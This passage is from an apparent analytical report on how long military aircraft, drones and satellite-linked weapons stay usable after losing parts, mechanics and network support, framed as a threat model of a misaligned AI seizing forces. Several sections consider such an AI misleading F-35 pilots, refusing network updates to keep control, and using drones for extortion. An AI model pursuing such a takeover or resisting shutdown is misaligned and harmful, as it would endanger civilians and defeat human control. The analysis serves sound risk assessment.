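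Take an invented part that fails once in 1,000 flying hours. If 24 aircraft each fly one four-hour sortie a day, they log 96 hours, and two spares last about 21 days. If the sorties last ten hours, as they might over the Pacific, the same two spares last just over eight days. Leftwich and colleagues repeated this calculation for 127 repairable parts in the real kit, assuming one sortie per aircraft per day:

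| Length of each sortie | Parts with less than 15 days of supply | Parts with less than 30 days of supply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 10 hours | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |

The kits are too small by their own policy's standard, but these figures don't mean that most F-15Cs would stop flying within a month. When a kit runs out of a part, no aircraft is grounded until another copy of that part fails. Only 70 of the 127 parts counted as critical to the mission, and mechanics could take some of the missing ones from grounded aircraft. The number of flyable aircraft in a squadron would probably fall over several weeks, at a rate that depends on a handful of scarce parts.

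Researchers have disagreed about whether 30 days is the right target. Beckley (2007) argued in *Sizing Mobility Readiness Spares Packages for Today's Warfighting Units* that the target was outdated because recent wars suggested that deliveries could begin sooner. He proposed smaller kits that would support a squadron for at least 20 days. Leftwich and colleagues worried that an enemy such as China could cut bases off from resupply for several days. They recommended buffer stocks, extra parts that a unit holds in case demand is higher or deliveries later than expected. Filling every gap in the kits would probably cost too much, so they suggested buying part of the missing stock and examined a five-day buffer as one option. A companion study, which RAND has not released publicly, models how far such stocks and different munitions loads would sustain operations.

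Smaller spare-parts kits save money by relying on steady deliveries, which a seizer might lose. Buffer stocks help a base keep fighting when it is cut off, and they would help just as much if its own government, rather than an enemy, had cut it off. Measures that make forces harder for China to isolate could therefore also keep any force that an AI seized usable for longer.

### Two wars that tested the kits

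The two wars with the best maintenance records were not a fair test of the 30-day assumption, because the aircraft in both kept receiving parts. Their records are more useful as evidence of how much support modern aircraft use.

In the months before the 1991 war, nearly every type of fighter that the US Air Force had sent to the Gulf was mission capable more than 75 per cent of the time. Once the fighting began, the rate fell for every type, in most cases by less than five percentage points, but by more than ten for three types, including the F-117A. The aircraft were flying about twice as many sorties a day as those at home, and for most types the break rate also roughly doubled at some point. As a result, many units had about four times as many breaks to repair each day. If such a fleet had received no repairs at all, half of it would have been grounded in just over three days, according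 to the decay model (with *b* at 0.20).

Pyles and Shulman attribute the high rates to ample supplies and improvised management. The units had many skilled mechanics, a daily cargo flight brought urgent parts from the United States in little more than a day, and the Air Force took parts from squadrons that had stayed behind. Some of those squadrons fell below 75 per cent although they were flying only at peacetime rates. They still had their mechanics and bases, and had lost only their priority for parts.

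During the war, planners also badly misjudged which parts units would need. Units arrived with full kits and received further shipments based on forecasts, but still ran short of some parts while others sat unused. F-117A crews needed far more replacement navigation units than expected because their sorties were longer. The F-111s flew too high to need their terrain-following radar, so demand for its parts fell. A seizer would face the same uncertainty, and without a supplier it couldn't get the parts it had failed to stock.

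In 1999, the US Air Force sent E-3s to Germany for NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo. The E-3 is a converted airliner that tracks aircraft by radar, and it was already old and complicated to maintain. The spares kits arrived two weeks late because there was no room for them on transport aircraft. The E-3s were nevertheless mission capable 87 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the whole US fleet that year. NATO kept its own E-3s and a large store of parts at the same base, and the Americans borrowed nearly 200 of those parts. The US aircraft flew about 1,500 hours in the campaign, so they borrowed roughly one part for every eight hours in the air.

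McCormick concluded that the high rate probably depended on NATO's parts and that the kits might not have been enough on their own. This supports the sceptic's claim that complicated aircraft need a constant flow of parts. But it also shows that a force can do well after its normal supply fails if it finds a stock of compatible parts nearby. A seizer that took an entire air base might control such a stock from the first day, though it would still need people to fetch and fit the parts.

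### How much of a fleet works on an ordinary day

The decay model starts with *N*₀, the number of working aircraft, which is well below the size of the fleet. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, defines the mission-capable rate as the percentage of time an aircraft can fly and perform at least one mission. Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025) puts the US Air Force's rate for fiscal year 2024 at 62 per cent, in a calculation that gives more weight to larger fleets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* counts each type of aircraft equally and gives 67 per cent, down from 71 per cent two years earlier.

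The mission-capable rate of the F-35, the most numerous stealth fighter, fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025 across the US services (McDonald, *GAO report finds F-35 sustainment challenges hinder aircraft availability*). The rate for the Air Force's version, the F-35A, was 38.6 per cent in 2025 (Defence Industry Europe, *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*). Only 28.5 per cent were ready for every mission, against a goal of 65 per cent. Parts shortages, corrosion and software problems all contributed. If someone had seized 100 typical F-35As in 2025, about 39 would have been able to carry out at least one type of mission.

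Mission-capable rates also leave out aircraft that are away at a depot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Different Spin* reports that counting them lowered availability to about 59 per cent for fighters and 45 per cent for bombers, in figures from some years after 2005. In *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, the Congressional Budget Office expects fighter availability to decline between 2026 and 2040 because more of the fighters will be F-35s.

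These figures support the sceptic's case because they describe fleets that have all their mechanics and suppliers. But they are a poor guide to the units a seizer would most want. The Kosovo E-3s far outperformed the rest of their fleet. *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (Ceder, 2026) reports that officials praised the F-35's performance in combat there despite its poor average. Units at war get the best aircraft and the first claim on parts, so a seizer that took over a force already deployed for combat would start with more working aircraft than the fleet averages imply. In a fleet with many grounded aircraft, mechanics also have more of them to strip for parts.

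### How long it takes to replace parts and mechanics

If the parts and mechanics disappeared, replacing them would take years. *Fixing Air Force Readiness Will Take Years, Top General Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a September 2025 estimate by Major General John Klein, a senior US Air Force operations officer, that it takes five to seven years to produce a seasoned maintainer. Klein also said that the Air Force was funding only about 80 per cent of its upkeep needs, and that even if the money arrived at once, contractors would need about two years to increase production. In the same magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness*, General Adrian Spain, the head of Air Combat Command, says that some parts ordered today would not start arriving for a year or two. Other parts are no longer made because their manufacturers have closed or switched to other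 products.

Even a very rich buyer can therefore remain short of parts. In September 2026, US Air Force leaders said their supply of aircraft parts was $14 billion short, according to Stassis (2026), *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say*.

These delays matter most to a seizer that wants to keep an air force for years. They have little bearing on the first month, when a seizer would depend on parts in stock and mechanics already at the base. Klein's two years is the time contractors need to raise output, but a factory already making a part could keep delivering it if its managers chose to.

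The training figure may also overstate the problem. A mechanic needs years of experience to diagnose an obscure electrical fault, but far less to refuel an aircraft or change a wheel. From 2027, the US Air Force plans to train new mechanics first as generalists, who learn the most common tasks on several types of aircraft and specialise later. An AI with access to the manuals might also guide inexperienced people through harder repairs, although nobody has shown that this could keep a squadron operating in combat. The seizer would still need people willing to follow its instructions.

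### Where the decay model fails

In the model, mechanics fix the same share of faults throughout, but a real squadron's stock of parts shrinks each week. Suppose that mechanics in a squadron of 24 aircraft fix 80 per cent of faults for the first 15 sorties per aircraft and then run out of parts. About 18 aircraft would still be usable at that point, but the number would fall to 12 after four more sorties each. If the parts had lasted, the squadron would have taken 34 sorties per aircraft to fall to 12, instead of 19. An observer who saw 18 aircraft flying in the third week might badly overestimate how many would be left in the fourth.

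The break rate also rises over successive flights if nobody replaces worn seals or tops up fluids. With no repairs, a break rate that started at 10 per cent and rose by two percentage points with each sortie would ground half the fleet after five sorties, compared with seven at a constant 10 per cent. Long flights also cause more wear than short ones, which is why RAND's kit calculation counts flying hours. In 1991, daily flying time per aircraft rose to about four and a half times the level at home, while daily breaks rose about fourfold in many units. This suggests that breaks depend more on hours flown than on the number of flights, but Pyles and Shulman found several other causes, including more demanding pilots.

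The model leaves out scheduled inspections and overhauls. These fall due after a set number of flying hours or months, so aircraft of similar age can need them at about the same time. An aircraft that flew 3.7 hours a day, the 1991 wartime average, would log about 110 hours in a month. Many combat aircraft go several hundred hours between major inspections, and the planners who size spares kits assume that a unit at war will postpone them. Skipping this work would do little to stop a seizer in the first weeks, but the risk of cracks and engine failures would grow over the following months and years.

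The model is also a poor guide to weapons that do not fly repeatedly. An FPV drone that explodes on its target flies only once, so it needs no maintenance between flights. A warship normally carries many of its mechanics, who can repair some faults for as long as they cooperate. Navies are also now developing ships that run for long periods without a crew.

An AI that seized aircraft might also fly ones that an air force would ground, because many safety rules exist to protect the crew and a drone has none aboard. In the 1991 Gulf War, break rates rose for most aircraft types, partly because pilots who expected to come under fire wanted every system working. Some analysts had predicted that break rates would fall because pilots would overlook minor faults in wartime. An AI would not fear for its life as those pilots did, but it would still need working weapons.

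If a seizer could ignore half of all grounding faults and keep flying, the effective break rate would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, and half the fleet would last for about 14 sorties without repairs instead of seven. Some of the ignored faults would cause crashes, however, and each crash would destroy parts that mechanics could have used on other aircraft.

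## What is lost when satellite links, software updates and data are cut off?

The effect of a cut depends on what the weapon was getting from the network: control, position and timing, or up-to-date information. A remotely steered drone fails as soon as it loses its control link, but its old maps may still be good enough for months. Position and timing come mainly from navigation satellites, such as the American GPS system. Up-to-date information covers maps, files on enemy radars and the records mechanics use to see what each machine needs.

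| What the network supplies | What stops at once | What fades over weeks or months | What can replace it on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Remote steering, and most attacks on moving targets | Little, since nobody can store a link | Software that flies the route and recognises the target |
| Position and timing | Precise navigation, if someone jams the signal | Access to encrypted signals, once the keys expire | Inertial navigation, map matching, a good clock |
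| Current knowledge | New mission plans and warnings | Accuracy of threat files, maps and maintenance records | Stored copies and the weapon's own sensors |

GPS is hard to withhold from a single user. The satellites broadcast to everyone and receive nothing back from the weapon, so their operators cannot tell who is using the signal. The US military can change the keys to its encrypted signal, but the open signal that phones use would still work. Switching that off would disrupt airliners, mobile networks and power grids, which use it to navigate or synchronise their clocks. Jamming is more practical because it affects only one area, though lawful forces in that area lose the signal too.

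A weapon without satellite navigation can use inertial navigation instead. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn since the last known position, and a computer adds them up to estimate the current one. If a sensor overstates acceleration by a constant amount *b*, the estimated position is wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a cheap sensor, makes a drone's estimated position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

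Without satellite navigation, aircraft and warships can use inertial navigation units, which typically drift by only about a nautical mile an hour. According to published US Air Force figures, half of the bombs fitted with a JDAM kit land within 5 metres of the aim point with GPS, and within 30 metres without it if the aircraft had an accurate position at release. Many cruise missiles can also correct their course by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Most large weapons would therefore be less accurate without satellite navigation, but still usable.

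### The F-35 and its data

The best-documented argument about lost data concerns the F-35 fighter. In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collects the official replies. Belgium's defence chief, General Frederik Vansina, saw no sign that this was possible and said that the F-35 is not a remote-controlled aircraft. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them to defend itself. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, still calls the kill switch a "false narrative" in *About the F-35*, and lists seven countries that it says have confirmed they can operate their jets independently.

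Independent analysts agree that no kill switch has been found in the F-35, but most of them think the United States doesn't need one. They argue that the jet depends on spare parts and on two ground-based computer systems, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) and its replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). These systems track each jet's condition, order parts, hold its technical records and load its mission plan before take-off.

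That plan includes the mission data file, a library of threats and targets. Every radar has a characteristic signal, and the jet's computer identifies what its sensors pick up by comparing it with the library, while the jet gives off as little radio energy as possible. The system then uses the enemy's known positions and the jet's stealth characteristics to plot the route on which radars are least likely to detect it. After landing, the crew downloads the sensor recordings, which analysts use to improve the next version of the file.

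Much of this work happens in the United States. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) describes a 90-person laboratory at a Florida air base that updates the files for Australia, Canada and Britain. It also cites the defence writer Bill Sweetman, who argues that updates must be rapid and frequent during a conflict. According to Sweetman, Britain asked for its own laboratory and the United States refused in 2009. US policy also bars foreign operators from testing the jet independently outside the United States.

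A jet cut off from updates keeps the last data file it received, which becomes outdated only as fast as the enemy's forces change. The file may stay accurate for months about which types of radar the enemy has, but mobile launchers can move within hours of the last update. An old file would hardly matter against a target with no air defences.

Analysts differ on how fast an F-35 fleet would decline without American support. According to TWZ, the fleet would quickly start becoming unusable, and the jets that still flew would lose much of their capability. In *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Justin Bronk also expects rapid degradation and eventually a fleet that is no longer viable. The Aviationist notes that ALIS and ODIN have no connection to the flight controls, so the jets would remain flyable, though maintenance would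 be harder and the software increasingly outdated. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as usable, since a jet that can take off may still be unfit to attack a well-defended country.

None of these three sources estimates the decline in days. The only such figure is an old one, reported in Dillow (2016), *F-35 Will Fly Despite Software Glitches That Could Ground the Entire Fleet*. Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, then head of the F-35 programme, said the jet could fly for at least 30 days without ALIS because none of the system's functions were absolutely critical to combat. GAO was unconvinced and warned that a failure in the central hub, which handled all US F-35 data and had no backup, could take the whole fleet offline. Bogdan's estimate was a minimum from an official defending his programme, and it covered only the loss of ALIS, with parts and mechanics still available.

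More recent evidence comes from Israel, the only operator allowed to fly the F-35 outside the ALIS network. It installs its own software and does its own depot maintenance, though it still buys parts abroad. Its air force has shown that the jet can operate for years without ALIS if another organisation does the same work, but not how long a fleet would last if ALIS were suddenly cut off with no substitute ready.

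A more basic drawback for a seizer is that the F-35 needs a pilot, so an AI that took over ODIN could not fly the jets itself. It might be able to mislead the pilots, since TWZ notes that an attacker could use the network to feed in false information.

The data problem may be easier for an AI than for an ally that has fallen out with Washington. Writing a threat library is largely desk work, which an AI could plausibly take over. The AI would still need fresh recordings of enemy radars and somewhere to test the files. It would also have a problem if it turned the jets on the country that built them, because the library was designed to recognise that country's enemies.

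### When Russia lost Starlink

Two wartime restrictions on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in 2026 provide better measurements of the effects of a cutoff than the F-35 debate. Ukraine had used Starlink since the first days of the Russian invasion in 2022, and Russian units had also obtained terminals without authorisation.

In late 2025, Russian units began mounting Starlink terminals on cheap attack drones. According to *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, a plywood and foam drone with a usual range of about 30 kilometres could now hit moving trucks up to 100 kilometres behind the front, because its pilot could watch live video all the way. Jammers designed to block ordinary drone radios had little effect on the satellite link.

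At Ukraine's request, SpaceX first made Starlink terminals disconnect when they moved faster than 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, which rules out their use on most fixed-wing drones, according to Welsch in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*. Then, in the first days of February 2026, it disconnected every terminal in Ukraine not on a government list of approved users. On 5 February, at least nine bloggers close to the Russian army reported failed connections along the front, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026).

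Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75 per cent after the Russian army was disconnected, then stayed at 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. The drop probably overstates how much Russian units used Starlink, because Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by late 2025 and Russian units are unlikely to have generated three quarters of the traffic. Only half of Ukraine's terminals were bought through official channels, and some of the missing traffic probably came from Ukrainian terminals that nobody had registered.

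A closer measure of fighting power is a Ukrainian commander's estimate, cited by Welsch, that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective in February. This is one officer's judgement of an enemy's performance, but other reports support it. A Ukrainian spokesman in the southern Zaporizhzhia region told reporters that Russian forces were making fewer FPV strikes and dropping more glide bombs instead. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

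In the first four months of 2026, Russian forces advanced by an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day, compared with 9.76 a year earlier. ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) concludes that Russia's loss of Starlink helped Ukraine but was not the main reason for the slowdown. It lists several causes, including better Ukrainian planning and heavier strikes on Russian supply routes and air defences.

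Weapons aimed at fixed targets remained in use. Russia launched 181 long-range drones a night in February, up 27 per cent from January. Many of these drones can follow a programmed route to a building or power station without a pilot. Fewer got through than in January, but Welsch attributes that largely to Ukraine's interceptor drones. One Russian blogger quoted by ISW had predicted that, without Starlink, it would be harder to hit moving targets such as rocket launchers, but that attacks on energy and industrial sites would continue.

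Russia also found substitutes of varying quality. OSW (2026) reports that Russian troops relied mainly on older means of communication for several days. By 9 February, they were receiving large numbers of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites, and drone units were using mesh networks more, in which each drone passes the signal on to the next. Welsch doubts that the Yamal satellites can meet military needs.

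Forecasts of a full recovery varied widely. Kolomychenko (2026) argued in February that Russian forces could replace Starlink. One Ukrainian commander thought they would need about six months to find an alternative. Welsch cites an estimate of one or two months for makeshift solutions but three to five years to regain the same efficiency. Flynn (2026), in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*, reports that in November, nine months after the cut, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was using its new Rassvet satellites for military communications. This suggests that a state with its own space industry can partly replace a lost network within a year, though it doesn't show whether Rassvet works as well as Starlink. A seizer without rockets or factories would have to rely on existing links.

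### When Ukraine's own links slowed down

The Starlink speed limit that had stopped Russian drones later affected Ukraine's. Ukrainian forces had been exempt because their terminals used special accounts on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which the Pentagon manages. On 14 October 2026, their drones also began to lose contact above certain speeds. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds of 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) cites reports that the White House was behind the restriction, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian presidents. Musk denied responsibility.

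The immediate effect was large. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites a project that counts recorded hits on Russian equipment, which found 71 per cent fewer on the first day than the average for the previous month. One day is a small sample, and the count relies on footage, which units may also have struggled to transmit. But one commander said his unit had lost drones worth more than $1 million on the first night. Others began testing how fast they could fly without losing the connection, and slower drones were easier for Russian gunners to shoot down.

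Air defence was affected much less. NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent during the October limits. Ukraine could also use fighter aircraft and ground-fired missiles against those drones, but it had few other ways to hit a moving truck far behind the front. Losing a link seems to do the most damage where a force has only one way to do a job.

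The small fall in October may not show what a longer restriction would do. Kuragina reports that the limits ended on 24 October and that President Zelensky announced their return on 12 November. SpaceX told Ukraine that no restrictions were in place, but two soldiers quoted in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) said they were still flying under a cap of 160 kilometres an hour. By then Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 jet drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the speed limit for successful strikes on electrical substations.

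### Weapons that carry their own software

A misaligned AI in a data centre would have to steer small drones over a link, as Ukrainian drone pilots do, or leave the flying to smaller programs on board, because the most capable models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. If the link were cut, only drones with such programs could carry on.

Software that helps drones work without a link already exists, but armies still prefer to have a link as well. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres, carries software intended to keep it working through jamming, yet Ukrainian units have fitted some Hornets with Starlink terminals. Kuragina considers drones with more autonomy, combined with several communication channels, the most realistic alternative to Starshield for Ukraine. A drone can fly to a fixed point without help fairly easily, but finding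 a particular truck on a busy road and telling it from a bus is much harder. A pilot watching video may still do that better than a program small enough to fit on a cheap drone.

Missiles depend least on a communications link. Once ordered to launch, a cruise missile with a stored route can reach a fixed target without one. Cutting the network might stop the attack if the launcher is still waiting for a remote command, but it would have no effect after launch.

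Onboard software is less useful for extortion than for destruction. A threat to attack a city works only if the seizer can call off the attack when the government gives in. An AI that has lost contact with its drones can't recall them, choose a new target or see whether they hit the last one. A government that knows this has less reason to negotiate. Cutting the links could therefore end a seizer's bargaining power but still leave people exposed to weapons already in the air.

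### Who gets to cut the link?

Ukraine's list of approved terminals worked because Ukraine and Russia used different terminals, which let SpaceX disconnect one side. The Ukrainian military reported only minor interruptions for some users. Even so, Russia paid people in Ukraine to register terminals for it and blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into doing the same.

A seizer of a state's own weapons would be using that state's terminals and accounts, which would already be on the list. If the lawful commanders knew exactly which machines they had lost, they could disconnect those individually. If they didn't, they would have to disconnect whole fleets, including the drones they needed to fight the seizer. October's 71 per cent fall gives a rough idea of how much they would lose, though it came from a speed limit on a service that otherwise kept working.

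All of this assumes that people control the network. In both Starlink cases, a company or a government could change the rules with a software update. An AI that had taken over the network as well as the weapons could refuse the update, keep its own links open and shut out everyone else. People would then have to disable the equipment physically. They could disconnect the ground stations linking the satellites to the internet, but modern satellites can pass traffic between themselves by laser and send it to a ground station in another country, so one government acting alone might not be able to cut them off. People could jam the links without anyone's permission, but jamming works over a limited area and is difficult against satellite links with narrow beams.

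How long this would take is uncertain, because it depends on how many countries host ground stations and how soon they agree to act.

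## How long did real forces last after losing their suppliers?

Armed forces have sometimes lost their foreign suppliers almost overnight and had to keep using the machines they already owned. Three cases have enough data to measure the decline: the Afghan Air Force after its American mechanics left in 2021, the Taliban's use of the same aircraft after they took Kabul, and Iran's American-built F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution. War, sabotage and smuggling also affected the numbers, so the loss of suppliers explains only part of what happened.

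### The Afghan Air Force in 2021

The United States gave the Afghan Air Force aircraft that Afghans could not yet maintain. Afghan mechanics knew the Mi-17, a Russian helicopter their country had flown since the Soviet occupation. According to Cunningham and Windrem's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, the Pentagon expected them to be able to maintain a Mi-17 fleet alone by 2019. Its 2016 decision to switch to the American UH-60 Black Hawk pushed that date back to 2030. Oryx (2022), a website that tracks military equipment using photographs and other public evidence, cites an American assessment that contractors did all the maintenance on the Black Hawks.

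Officials knew about the danger by January 2021, when SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, finished an audit whose public version is *Afghan Air Forces* (2022). The audit found that none of the American-led advisers to the Afghan air units believed the units could sustain themselves without outside help. That same month, the air force's advisers judged that without contractors no type of aircraft could stay combat-effective for more than a few months. The exact time would depend on the stock of parts, the Afghan mechanics' skill and the timing of the withdrawal.

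The contractors left in May and June. Leaving aside those who worked on the Mi-17, SIGAR (2021) counted 409 contract mechanics in April and 101 in June. Five of the air force's seven types of aircraft became less ready in June, and SIGAR gives figures for two of them:

| | UH-60 Black Hawk (transport helicopter) | AC-208 (armed light aircraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable aircraft in Afghanistan, end of June | 33 | 10 |
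| Contract mechanics, April | 198 | 41 (shared with the unarmed C-208) |
| Contract mechanics, June | 56 | 12 (shared with the unarmed C-208) |
| Afghan mechanics qualified for basic work, as a share of those needed | 90 per cent | 233 per cent |
| Afghan mechanics qualified for the most advanced work, as a share of those needed | none | 125 per cent |
| Readiness in April and May | 77 per cent | 93 per cent |
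| Readiness in June | 39 per cent | 63 per cent |

If readiness falls by the same proportion every month, the time it takes to halve is

*T* = *t* ln 2 / ln(*R*₀/*R*₁)

where *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the readiness rates before and after, and *t* is the time between them. With one month between the May and June figures, the halving time is just over one month for the Black Hawks (1.02) and just under two for the AC-208s (1.8). At that pace, about 20 per cent of the Black Hawks would have been ready in July and 10 per cent in August.

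These projections are rough because two figures aren't enough to establish a curve. They may also be too optimistic for a complete cutoff, because 56 contractors were still working on the Black Hawks in June. But the June figure is consistent with the recollection of former Afghan general Sami Sadat, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*, that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months.

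The loss of mechanics seems to explain the Black Hawk figures, since no Afghan was qualified for the harder repairs. The AC-208 had more than enough qualified Afghans at every level, yet its readiness fell by a third. Part of that fall may be chance, because 30 percentage points in a fleet of ten is only three aircraft. The Taliban were also advancing across the country, which increased battle damage and led the remaining contractors to move to Kabul. Kabul became the repair centre for almost every type of aircraft, so one that broke down at a provincial airfield had to get there or wait for a travelling team.

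Heavier use of the remaining working aircraft also contributed. The air force flew 11,346 hours between April and June, close to the previous quarter's 11,302 and below the 13,933 flown in the third quarter of 2020, but it had fewer working aircraft to fly them. Each of the 167 usable aircraft averaged about 45 minutes a day, roughly a fifth of what US fighters flew in the 1991 Gulf War. If the Black Hawks' total hours stayed the same while the number ready for use halved, each working helicopter flew twice as much. According to SIGAR, every type was flying at least 25 per cent beyond its recommended maintenance interval.

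Breakdowns therefore led to harder flying, which caused more breakdowns. A decay model with a constant breakdown rate leaves out this feedback. Afghan commanders had little choice but to fly this much. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) explains that the army could not move supplies by road fast enough, so units under attack depended on aircraft for ammunition, food and water. A group that seized aircraft but had no garrisons to supply could fly them less.

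To replace the contractors, American planners set up a parts depot in another country and planned to have mechanics outside Afghanistan guide Afghans through repairs by video. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (Losey, 2021) reports that John Sopko, the head of SIGAR, doubted this would work, partly because many Afghans had no reliable electricity or internet access. But once the contractors began to leave, more Afghan mechanics came to work and took responsibility for tools and supplies, and the advisers credited this with delaying the worst of the predicted decline.

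Nobody knows how far readiness would have fallen, because the government collapsed on 15 August. Cunningham and Windrem conclude that an air force falls apart within weeks without constant support, but dozens of Afghan aircraft could still make an international flight some ten weeks after most of the contractors had gone. As the Taliban entered Kabul, pilots flew at least 46 aircraft to Uzbekistan and 18 to Tajikistan, with more than 500 people on board, according to Oryx. Some of these aircraft may have belonged to the special-operations wing, which had its own fleet. Oryx also repeats a report that readiness had dropped to 30 per cent of its earlier level by June, which looks too low given the escape and SIGAR's figures.

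An air force that can no longer supply its army or answer calls for air strikes may still have many aircraft that can fly one more mission. Those aircraft are nearly useless to a commander fighting a war, but they might be enough for someone who seized them to carry out a single attack, provided somebody had fuelled and armed them.

### The same aircraft under the Taliban

The Taliban inherited far fewer aircraft than the Afghan government had owned. Some had been flown out of the country, and American troops had sabotaged many others. About 100 US soldiers disabled aircraft at Kabul airport with sledgehammers and similar tools, because their orders ruled out explosives. Their commander said they found 73 aircraft but did not say how many they disabled. The Taliban also had no contractors and no official source of American parts.

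The Taliban did have the air bases and workshops, which survived largely undamaged, and some of the old air force's personnel. They had offered these personnel an amnesty and encouraged them to return to their bases. In *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind*, Everstine reports a Taliban claim that about 4,300 members of the old air force had joined the new one. In the civil war of the 1990s, the Taliban had also used Afghan pilots and mechanics who had changed sides to fly and maintain captured MiG-21 fighters and other Soviet aircraft.

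*Far From Finished* (Mitzer, Müller and Oliemans, 2022) found at least six Black Hawks in Taliban service in November 2022, 15 months after the takeover. Another had crashed that September. Many observers had expected the Taliban to keep the helicopters flying for a few months at most. Müller estimated that six to eight were in use by May 2025 (Militarnyi, *The Taliban have managed to restore some of the UH-60A Black Hawks*). Serial numbers in photographs show that mechanics were returning grounded helicopters to service. Of the 12 Black Hawks that observers listed at Kabul airport in September 2021, at least four later flew for the Taliban, and Müller identified one of those only in 2025.

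Six to eight helicopters are 13 to 18 per cent of the 45 Black Hawks in the old air force's inventory, or 18 to 24 per cent of the 33 that were usable in the country in June 2021. They are 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 or so that the Taliban captured. The share of captured helicopters is a better measure of what mechanics can do with a damaged fleet, while the first two shares are better measures of how much of a force survives a collapse.

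The wider fleet also seems to have grown at first. A Taliban inventory in January 2022 listed 81 aircraft, 41 of them operational, and a spokesman claimed more than 50 that June. Müller told RFE/RL in 2023 that photographs and videos pointed to about 50, which would be 37 per cent of the 136 operational aircraft the old air force had in December 2020. But at least eight of the Taliban's aircraft were old Soviet types that their mechanics had brought out of storage or restored, so the surviving share of the old fleet is nearer to 30 per cent. The most recent total, in India TV News' *Afghanistan strikes ISIS bases in Pakistan* (2026), is 34 aircraft, but it is weak evidence of a decline because it comes from a website that ranks air forces and may count differently.

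Most of the independent evidence comes from one small group of researchers who study published images. A photograph can show that a helicopter flew on a particular day, but not how often it flies, whether its radios and sensors work, or whether a Western air force would consider it safe. Counts of helicopters seen flying are therefore not comparable with SIGAR's readiness rates, since eight helicopters that fly occasionally could be much less useful than eight that are ready every morning.

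Wrecked aircraft supplied many of the parts. In September 2021 the Taliban moved at least one damaged Black Hawk and one damaged MD-530, a small attack helicopter, by road from Ghazni to Kandahar to strip them for parts, and collected other wrecks from the Panjshir valley. American sabotage may have unintentionally added to this supply. Soldiers with hand tools broke a lot of cockpit electronics but couldn't easily destroy every engine, gearbox and rotor blade, so an aircraft beyond repair could still supply parts for another.

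The Taliban also used their aircraft lightly. They flew troops, cargo and officials, and held some exercises, parades and limited operations against insurgents, whereas the old air force had been trying to hold off a nationwide offensive. If a helicopter flies only once a fortnight, its mechanics have time to find a part or work out a repair by trial and error, without the delay causing a defeat in battle.

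Some aircraft in good condition stayed on the ground because nobody could fly them. The Taliban captured two A-29 attack aircraft intact, but by late 2022 every qualified pilot appeared to have fled or gone into hiding. A pilot shortage also seems to have held up work on four C-130 transports, though the engines on one ran successfully in June 2022. The Taliban also tested a captured ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone, in May 2022, but there is little public information about how many of these drones they can fly.

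Taliban mechanics were still restoring old aircraft in late 2026. Video from November shows an L-39, a Czech-built jet trainer, flying from Kabul after about 16 years on the ground, according to the Greek aviation magazine article *Οι Ταλιμπάν επανέφεραν σε πτητική κατάσταση ένα L-39 Albatros* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). Aircraft that look derelict can evidently fly again if skilled people have years to work on them.

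### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran's F-14s provide a much longer record. The F-14 was among the most complicated fighters of its day, with wings that changed position in flight and a radar designed to guide the long-range Phoenix missile. The Shah's government ordered 80 in the 1970s and received 79 before the revolution. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), the sale included ten years of spare parts. When Iran lost its supplier, it therefore had far more parts than the 30-day kit that a US squadron takes to war.

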